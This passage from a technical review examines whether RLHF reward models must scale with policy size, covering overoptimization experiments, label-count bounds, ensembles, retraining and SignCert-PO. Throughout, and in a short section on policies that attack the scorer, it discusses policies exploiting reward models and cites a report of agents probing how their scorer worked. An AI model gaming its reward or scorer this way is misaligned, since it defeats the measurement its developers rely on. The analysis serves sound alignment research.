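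The results with Thinking judges are the clearest evidence that a larger policy can outgrow a fixed scorer. They seem to conflict with the equal peaks in the 2022 experiment, but Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues located it by training step. If the 8-billion policy moved about two and a half times as fast as the 4-billion one, both could have peaked at the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues kept some KL records, but they can't confirm this from the records because they could not fully reconstruct how earlier analysis code had processed them. For a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps, a faster policy would still peak sooner.

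The peak steps are also uncertain because ratings moved a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter policy under a trained Thinking judge fell from 577 to 501 between steps 450 and 460, while a similar policy under an untrained Thinking judge rose from 414 to 542. Each published curve also shows only a single training run. Such noise alone probably doesn't explain a difference of 190 steps between two peaks, but the exact values deserve little weight.

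### Why the Elo fit cannot show that sizes must match

Raychev and colleagues summarized the runs with a formula in which the Elo rating rises by a constant amount each time the policy or the judge doubles in size. They fitted these gains to the average of the five best checkpoints.

| | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the policy | 176 | 119 |
| Doubling the judge | 136 | 116 |

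The formula accounts for 95% of the variation among 16 runs, though a close fit is not surprising with six adjustable coefficients. It adds one gain from a larger policy and a separate gain from a larger judge, so it is not evidence that the two should grow together. The case for growing them in step depends on whether a larger judge helps more when the policy is larger.

To see what is missing, let $p$ be the number of doublings by which the policy exceeds 4 billion parameters, and let $q$ be the same for the judge. A formula that allows the sizes to interact is

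$$\text{Elo} = E_0 + A\,p + B\,q + C\,p\,q$$

For Answer-Only judges, $A$ is about 176 and $B$ is about 136. If $C$ is zero, doubling the judge's size adds about 136 points at any policy size. If $C$ is positive, a larger policy benefits more from a larger judge, as we would expect if the two must grow in step. If $C$ is negative, a larger policy benefits less.

The researchers' formula has no term for how policy size and reward model size interact. Their runs could not have measured one, because they always held one network at 4 billion parameters while they varied the other.

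| | Policy 0.6B | Policy 1.7B | Policy 4B | Policy 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 14B | | | tested | |
| Judge 8B | | | tested | |
| Judge 4B | tested | tested | tested | tested |
| Judge 1.7B | | | tested | |
| Judge 0.6B | | | tested | |

In every tested pair, either $p$ or $q$ is zero, so the product $pq$ is zero too. Any value of $C$ fits these runs equally well. For an 8-billion policy with an 8-billion Answer-Only judge, the formula predicts about $1{,}780 + C$. With $C = 100$, doubling the judge would be worth 236 points to the larger policy, and with $C = -100$ it would be worth 36. Training policies at some of the empty corners of the table would measure $C$. (An additive formula does imply a way to divide a fixed compute budget between the two networks, but that is a question of cost.)

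Two of the tested pairs total 12 billion parameters, and which pair did better depended on the kind of judging. Under Answer-Only judging, an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge reached 1,645, while a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion judge reached 1,513. Under Thinking judging, the pair with the larger judge did better, at 1,488 against 1,402.

The fit also leaves out the decline after a policy's peak, because it uses each run's best checkpoints, selected by the gold judge. A policy that peaks early and then collapses can still get a high value. A developer without a gold judge might keep training past the peak. Across the eight pairings, policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training under Answer-Only judges and 130 under Thinking judges.

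All these ratings come from one gold judge, an Answer-Only model from the same family as the smaller judges. It gave one of its highest ratings to a checkpoint where 94% of the stories opened with the same line. The researchers had a second judge, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from policies trained under Answer-Only and Thinking judges. It preferred the Answer-Only side in 42 of 80 comparisons. The original Elo gaps predict that the Answer-Only side would win about 69% of comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges, but it won 43% and 63%. The researchers acknowledge that the check is inconclusive, with only 40 comparisons per setting. It casts some doubt on the advantage of Answer-Only judges, and it did not test the effects of policy or judge size.

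### Reward models up to ten times the policy's size

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, part of Nvidia's work on reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. Each reward model returns a single score. They used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, so the reward models ranged from the same size as the policy to about 10 times larger. They evaluated the results with outside benchmarks instead of a gold reward. One benchmark was ArenaHard, in which a language model compares answers to difficult user requests. Its "style control" setting is meant to separate an answer's substance from features such as length and formatting.

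The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the highest style-controlled ArenaHard score. With the 7-billion reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on whether style control was on, which suggests that part of its improvement was only stylistic. The training curves support this, because the policy raised its reward by writing longer and longer answers, while answer length was much more stable under the 72-billion reward model. The 7-billion reward model was the same size as the policy, so equal size did not prevent this kind of exploitation.

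The effect on other skills was smaller. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 3% higher with the 72-billion-parameter reward model than with the 7-billion-parameter one. Results on programming benchmarks differed by less than 1%.

The smaller reward model also made training less stable, and it broke down after about 350 steps. The researchers extended this to 950 steps by averaging the training loss differently and compressing extreme rewards into a fixed range. The ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, although the style-controlled score was 45.8, slightly below the 46.6 they reached without limiting the rewards. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter policy and the 72-billion-parameter reward model, they removed these measures, along with a KL penalty, and the results were about the same or slightly better. A larger reward model helps partly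 by providing a steadier signal, and careful training can provide some of that steadiness with less compute.

The size comparison used one policy, so it doesn't show how the best reward model changes as policies grow. The final Nemotron-Cascade models allow a rough comparison, because the researchers trained policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters against the same 72-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives scores before and after this training, the first of several reinforcement learning stages.

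| Benchmark | 8-billion policy | 14-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 → 86.4 | 86.9 → 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 59.6 → 70.3 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 → 33.3 | 34.5 → 38.8 |

The larger policy gained less on every benchmark except software repair. It also started with a higher score each time, so it had less room to improve on tests with a maximum score of 100.

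### Earlier signs of shrinking gains

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, had already found that larger policies gain less from RLHF. They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with the same recipe. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gains also shrank as the policy grew with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the small size of the first reward model was probably not the only cause. The researchers suggest that inaccurate reward models may be responsible, but a larger policy also has fewer mistakes left to correct.

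The same study trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. When it wrote four answers to each prompt during PPO training, it reached 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger. With sixteen answers per prompt, the scores were 53.0 and 53.6, so the extra sampling halved the gap. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences in Chinese, the policy did better with the smaller reward model. The researchers suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.

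Hou and colleagues also tested each reward model by using it to choose the best of several answers. Larger reward models and more answers to choose from substantially improved the results, but training the policy achieved only part of that improvement. A reward model's ability to pick good answers was therefore an unreliable guide to how much it would improve a policy.

### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to training value

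Developers usually evaluate a reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs, where its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks the way people did. Raychev and colleagues found that this accuracy did not predict how well a reward model trains a policy, so developers cannot rely on it to choose a reward model's size. Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges at every size, yet the Answer-Only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight pairings. Even among versions of one judge, the most accurate did not always train the best policy. A 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a stronger policy.

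A fixed test contains answers the policy might never write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of existing answer pairs and pairs written by the starting policy. A more capable reward model labelled all the pairs. The one of the five trained only on existing pairs ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but 59% of the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63% of existing pairs correctly and 66% of the policy's. A reward model scores only the policy's own answers during the policy's training, so accuracy on those answers matters more than accuracy on existing ones. The policy also changes as it trains, so even a test built from its early answers becomes outdated.

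Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose that one reward model gives two answers 0.50 and 0.51, and another gives them 0 and 1. Both rank the pair the same way, but the first gives the policy almost no reason to change. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right]$$

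The variance, $\mathrm{Var}$, is the square of the standard deviation $s$ in the earlier formula for the gain in reward. When the variance is low, the time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. If the variance falls a thousandfold, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. The result applies whether or not the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

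They tested this on a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the five trained reward models, they built one that ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly equal scores. The policy's true reward rose much more slowly under this model than under the less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, true improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on existing pairs. The researchers point out that the artificial model makes accuracy look like a worse predictor than it would among ordinary reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

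Variance matters most early in training, when it is hard to make any progress, but accuracy matters more later because the policy eventually exploits the reward model's errors. The kind of error also affects overoptimization. Two judges might both rank 80% of pairs correctly, with one making its mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal in quality and the other always favouring stories with a certain opening. The policy gains little by exploiting the first judge's mistakes, but it can learn to use the second judge's favourite opening every time.

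In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small T5 language models to answer questions and got better results with moderately accurate reward models than with the most accurate ones. They scored the trained policies with other reward models that were only 70–78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used in training. Evaluation errors could therefore explain some of the apparent paradox. They also used one reward model architecture and did not vary its size, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reward models should grow.

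Benchmarks are also less informative near the top of their range. In the Nvidia experiments, accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, rose only from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 95.2% at 72 billion. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not always produce the best policy. They suggest that small differences above 90% are of little use in predicting whether a policy can exploit the reward model.

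Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model can also differ from one policy to another, since a reward model may give one policy's answers well-separated scores and another's nearly equal ones. They trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model changed with the starting policy. This complicates the earlier argument, which treated the amount of optimization a reward model can withstand as a function of its size alone. If that amount also depends on the policy, a developer can't measure it once with a small policy and apply the result to larger ones.

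### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It starts from the solution to the standard RLHF objective, $\pi^* = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Rearranging this formula gives the reward that would have produced a particular policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

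The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Substituting the reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The developer adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as one would train a reward model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy assigns a 73% chance to the preferred answer when the two logarithms differ by 10. The preferred answer must then have become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the other as it was before training. Such a factor is possible because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model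 produces one at a time.

In DPO the reward and the policy are one network, so the size ratio and the growth exponent are both always 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that policies trained this way still overoptimize, so equal size is not enough to prevent overoptimization. The smaller models relied more heavily on length, which suggests that growing the reward and the policy together helps somewhat.

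DPO can't show whether a larger policy needs a larger reward model, because a developer can't enlarge one without the other. Unlike ordinary RLHF, DPO in its original form learns only from recorded pairs of answers, so nothing scores or penalizes any strange new answers the policy starts to write. This may contribute to the decline. Raychev and colleagues avoided this problem with an online version of DPO, in which the policies kept writing new pairs and a separate judge decided which story was better. Because the judge is a second network, a developer using this version must again decide how large it should be.

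### Policies that attack the scorer

None of the experiments above showed a policy deliberately exploiting its reward model. The equal peaks in the 2022 experiment came from policies that Gao and colleagues considered too weak to do so. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not identify why their 8-billion-parameter policy declined early. If deliberate exploitation appears only above some level of ability, experiments could show no effect of policy size until policies reach that level.

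In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked. The scorer was not a reward model, but a policy with the same interest in its reward model could deliberately search it for errors, a behavior the 2022 experiments left out.

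## Whether more labels, ensembles or retraining can replace a larger reward model

If larger policies do find a reward model's errors sooner, enlarging the reward model is only one possible remedy. The fourth premise of the argument that reward models must grow in step with policies is that no other remedy is cheaper. Whether that is true depends partly on how often the developer has to pay. A larger reward model uses more compute for every answer it scores, and a reinforcement learning run scores a great many answers. Extra labels take people's time only once, and the reward model trained on them scores answers as fast as before.

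### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model on different numbers of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, although the fitted coefficients changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with reward model size. For best-of-n, they ran every combination of reward model size and number of comparisons.

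With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 and left the policy's gold score unchanged. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as those four passes, lowered the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score. The reward models needed information that repeating the old examples could not supply.

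Larger reward models needed nearly as many labels as smaller ones to pass this threshold, so extra parameters could not replace the first few thousand labels. The researchers note that some of their internal results contradicted this finding, so it may be specific to their set-up. Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as the number of comparisons grew, so labels and size are partly complements.

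Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether the loss came from model size or from data. They found what they call weak evidence for this by comparing validation loss with the gold reward at best-of-1,000. If the guess is right, a developer can make a reward model more robust by adding either labels or parameters, and the fourth premise depends on their prices. But best-of-1,000 reaches a KL divergence of only about 6 nats from the starting policy. The validation comparisons also came from the starting policy, so two reward models with the same loss could still differ in accuracy after training changes the policy.

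### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for how the number of comparisons limits the gain. They extend the model behind their limit on KL divergence, in which gold rewards are independent normal draws, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the starting policy ignores them. Each answer is now relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed $K$. Its expected gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

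$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ comes from a standard inequality. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $P$ be the distribution of the trained policy's choices and $Q$ that of the starting policy's, and let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen answer and $t$ is any positive number. Under the starting policy, $R$ is a normal draw, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that minimizes the bound gives the earlier limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

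The part with $M$ comes from counting. The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers, and the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best compared answer that is relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most $2pM$ of these. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum is never larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

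$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The exponential on the right is at least 1, so the right side is at most $(1+2pM)$ times that exponential. The left side is at least $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ by Jensen's inequality, because the exponential function is convex. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that minimizes the bound gives $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

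The researchers construct a policy that comes close to this limit. Comparing about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers with one another takes at most $M$ comparisons and ranks them all. For each prompt, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant ranked answers at random and picks the highest-ranked. Picking the best of $s$ answers instead of a random one uses at most $\log s$ nats of the policy's budget, so the policy stays within it. If annotators sometimes err in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well once there are many answers. For large $K$ and $M$, this policy gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit.

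Because of the logarithm, small increases in optimization require many more labels. The table uses $p = 1$ and $\log M$ as the KL divergence that $M$ comparisons can support.

| Comparisons | Usable KL (nats) | Ideal gain (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.3 |

Each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. With the constructed policy it takes about 7.4 times as many, because the number of comparisons, $M$, appears there under a square root. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ideal gain by a factor of only about 1.4. If comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another, the gain rises by a larger factor, about 2.1 with $p = 0.01$.

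To test the formula over that range, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and added prompts to reach larger totals. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Returns diminished quickly under either formula, even when about a third of the labels were wrong.

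The good fit doesn't show that the proxies had reached the ceiling. Best-of-8,192 uses about 8 nats, which a few thousand comparisons would support if $p$ were 1, yet the gold reward kept rising as the number of comparisons grew to 300,000. Either comparisons carry over very poorly between prompts, with $p$ around half a percent or lower, or ordinary training extracts much less from comparisons than an ideal method would. The researchers also trained no policy. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

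The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's size, so in this theory a developer who keeps enlarging the reward model without buying more labels eventually gains nothing. That weakens the case that growing the reward model in step with the policy is enough, but it doesn't make labels a good substitute. If a policy needs 10 nats of KL divergence and one 100 times larger needs 3.2 times as much, the number of comparisons would have to rise from about 22,000 to about 79 trillion. Real training runs need fewer, because much of the KL divergence in PPO comes from changes unrelated to the reward.

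The theory's main weakness is that it treats the gold rewards of different answers as unrelated, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. A real reward model is useful because it generalizes. If annotators reject a few answers with invented facts, it can learn to mark down invented facts in answers that nobody compared. Much of this ability comes from the language model it started as, and larger language models usually generalize better. A larger model or a better kind of pretraining could therefore add information that the comparisons don't contain.

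### Pretraining the reward model

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that first trains reward models without human labels. The researchers collected answers from many language models. The reward model receives a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and learns to give a higher score when both answers come from the same language model. They then fine-tune the reward model on a smaller set of answers that people have ranked. During reinforcement learning, the policy scores well when its answer resembles a good reference answer.

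Researchers trained POLAR reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and compared them with several conventional ones. The strongest of the conventional models was a version of WorldPM, which has 72 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15 million preference comparisons. The researchers used each reward model to train four policies and scored the policies on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

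| Policy | Before training | WorldPM (72B) | POLAR (1.8B) | POLAR (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The smaller POLAR model beat WorldPM with every policy, including one 18 times POLAR's size. On this evidence, a reward model 0.06 times the size of its policy can train it better than one 2.25 times the policy's size.

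However, unlike WorldPM, POLAR had a reference answer to compare against. Dou and colleagues measured the two advantages separately for the InternLM3 policy, which averaged 56.49 before training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one, and the references added 1.9 and 1.0. The gap between the two sizes shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6, as we would expect if pretraining can partly substitute for size. But the larger POLAR model still did better with every policy, and with Llama 3.1 its lead was 3.6 points. Using references also requires a person or a stronger model to write one for each training prompt. The references didn't account for the whole gain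 by themselves, since fine-tuning the InternLM3 policy directly on them left it at 56.44, no better than before.

POLAR reward models improve with size, though slowly. Across five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the validation loss on the pretraining task fell as parameter count to the power −0.0425. At that rate, a model ten times larger has about 9% lower loss, and halving the loss would take a model about 12 million times larger. This loss measures how well the model tells policies apart, so we can't use it to calculate how much optimization the reward model withstands.

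Large-scale pretraining on preferences helped less with WorldPM. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from WorldPM, which had already been trained on millions of comparisons, and another from the ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, both on 82,000 comparisons. The WorldPM version did better early in training, but the ordinary one caught up and finished slightly ahead, with 95.2% accuracy on RewardBench against 94.1%. Accuracy at this level is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, and the researchers report no policy trained with the WorldPM version. Still, the result suggests that a 72-billion-parameter language model may already know most of what general preference data can teach it.

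### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score each answer together. If every model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $k$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging three models cuts the variance to two thirds of its original value, and averaging ten cuts it to 55%. Adding more models cannot bring it below half, because averaging does not remove an error that all of them share.

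Besides averaging the scores of an ensemble's members, Coste and colleagues (2023) tried two more conservative rules. One gives each answer the lowest score from any member. The other, called uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. Both rules keep the policy from being rewarded for an answer that only one member wildly overrates, and both reduced overoptimization in the experiments. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that policies still exploited irrelevant features when every member rewarded them, because a penalty for disagreement does nothing when the members agree. More recently, Zhai and colleagues have reduced the computation needed to train an ensemble by giving each member a small set of adjustable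 parameters instead of training several full reward models.

Ono and colleagues also used uncertainty-weighted optimization to compare a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones that together had about the same capacity. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which a gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. On a summarization task, the ensemble's win rate was 7 to 26 percentage points lower than the single model's across all four settings. Making the ensemble members larger didn't help the smallest policy either.

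The ensemble did better on AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a single reward model lowered its win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while training against the ensemble left it at 38.3%. A 3-billion-parameter policy started at 47.9%. It fell to 42.3% with the single model but only to 46.9% with the ensemble. The ensemble prevented most or all of the damage, but both policies would have done about as well with no reinforcement learning. Four of the six ensemble results, including both on AlpacaFarm, each come from a single training run, so the exact margins are uncertain. The results give little reason to split a fixed amount of scoring compute among several small reward models.

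### Retraining as the policy moves

A developer can also replace the reward model during training, using comparisons of the policy's current answers. Christiano and colleagues did this in their 2017 experiments. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which the gold reward is $d(a - b\log d)$ after the policy moves a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) from its starting point.

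Suppose the policy covers the distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. The formula starts afresh each time, so one round of length $d/k$ gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R = d\left(a - b\log d + b\log k\right)$$

Retraining gains $b\,d\log k$ over a single reward model, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. It doesn't change the $a$ term, so it doesn't help with losses to random noise in the scores.

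With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the invented values from an earlier example, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats with a height of 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds ($k = 2$) is predicted to raise it to 3.0. To do as well, a single reward model would need $b$ to fall from its old value $b_0$ to $b_0(1 - \log k/\log d)$, which here is 0.22, a cut of nearly half.

If each round continues to its own peak, $k$ rounds take the policy $k$ times as far as one round, which multiplies the KL divergence by $k^2$. If a policy 100 times larger undergoes 10 times as much KL divergence, three or four rounds with reward models of the original size would be enough, whereas scaling the reward model in step with the policy would make it 100 times larger.

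These numbers are optimistic. In the example, four rounds already bring each one down to about 1.3 nats, and the formula fails at small distances, so Gao and colleagues expect the gain to stop at some maximum $k$. Each round also needs its own labels, and training must wait while people supply them. $b$ may not stay constant either, since annotators may find it harder to choose between two answers as both improve. However, the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived doesn't apply to fresh comparisons, because their theorem assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance. They leave comparisons collected during training to future work.

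Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained reward models without any new labels. They reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to the ones that the current policy is more likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_i(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_1(y_2 \mid x)}$$

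where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. If both answers have become half as likely, the comparison counts a quarter as much.

In Ackermann and colleagues' theory, a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly must make some errors, and training on the starting policy's answers makes those errors smallest on that policy's answers. They show that even unlimited labels don't fix this, because the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's. Reweighting makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers at the expense of others. A reward model large enough to be exact everywhere would not need this correction, so reweighting is a substitute for capacity.

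The experiments used up to three stages, with the reward model retrained at the start of each new stage. On summarization, the method raised the win rate of policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters by 9 to 28 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. On short chatbot answers, the gain was about 3 points. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4% against 57.0%.

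Much of this gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the better reward model. At each stage the researchers also made the penalty measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one training run per method, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, changing only the penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the penalty. The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly, which turns a factor of a million into 1.01.

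An earlier method, which retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers with machine-made labels, did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. Retraining on new answers may help little unless their labels are reliable.

### Discounting scores that a small error could reverse

The remaining substitute leaves the reward model unchanged and changes how the policy learns from it. In many reinforcement learning methods, the policy generates a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If an error in the reward model flips the sign, training can reinforce an answer it should suppress. Ono and colleagues therefore estimate how easily each sign could flip.

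The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features $h_j$, which describe answer $j$, by a list of weights $v$. The advantage is then $A_j = v \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. Changing the weights by an amount of length $\epsilon$ can shift the advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$. The smallest change that flips the sign is therefore

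$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 1$, an answer with $\Delta_j = 4$ keeps 75% of its influence and one with $\Delta_j = 1.25$ keeps 20%. The factor is negative when $\Delta_j$ is below 1, which reverses the direction of the update. The researchers set $\epsilon$ so that $\Delta_j < \epsilon$ for a chosen share of answers, which was 40% in some runs.

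The calculation adds almost no training time, because the reward model has already computed the features. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, a training step took 7.47 seconds with the method and 7.54 without it. The table gives win rates for policies from two model families. The reward models used the same base models as the policies, so the two were always about the same size.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
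|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summarization, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The method helped most where the reward model was small or had few labels. The gain for the smallest policy was large with 116,000 comparisons and shrank as the researchers added more. A substitute for size and labels should behave this way, since it has less to correct when the reward model is good. The method could therefore save less for a developer who already has a large reward model. The comparison across sizes is imperfect, because a different judge scored the larger policies.

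SignCert-PO doesn't remove the need to keep the policy near its starting point. When the KL penalty was very weak, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. The researchers also chose each method's settings using the gold judge's win rates, which a developer training on real human preferences could not do cheaply.

Ordinary training performed very differently in the two most recent sets of experiments. Ackermann et al. and Ono et al. both trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on summarization and scored it with the same 8-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary training reached 62.9% in the first study and 21.0% in the second, where even SignCert-PO reached only 60.0%. The studies used different learning algorithms and KL penalties, and those choices apparently mattered as much as the remedy. A fair test of the fourth premise would require tuning ordinary training first,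 then comparing a substitute with a larger reward model on the same budget. Gao et al. (2022) came closest with a grid of reward model sizes and label counts, but their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and they did not vary the training method or the number of rounds.

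## Whether judging an answer needs as much capacity as producing it

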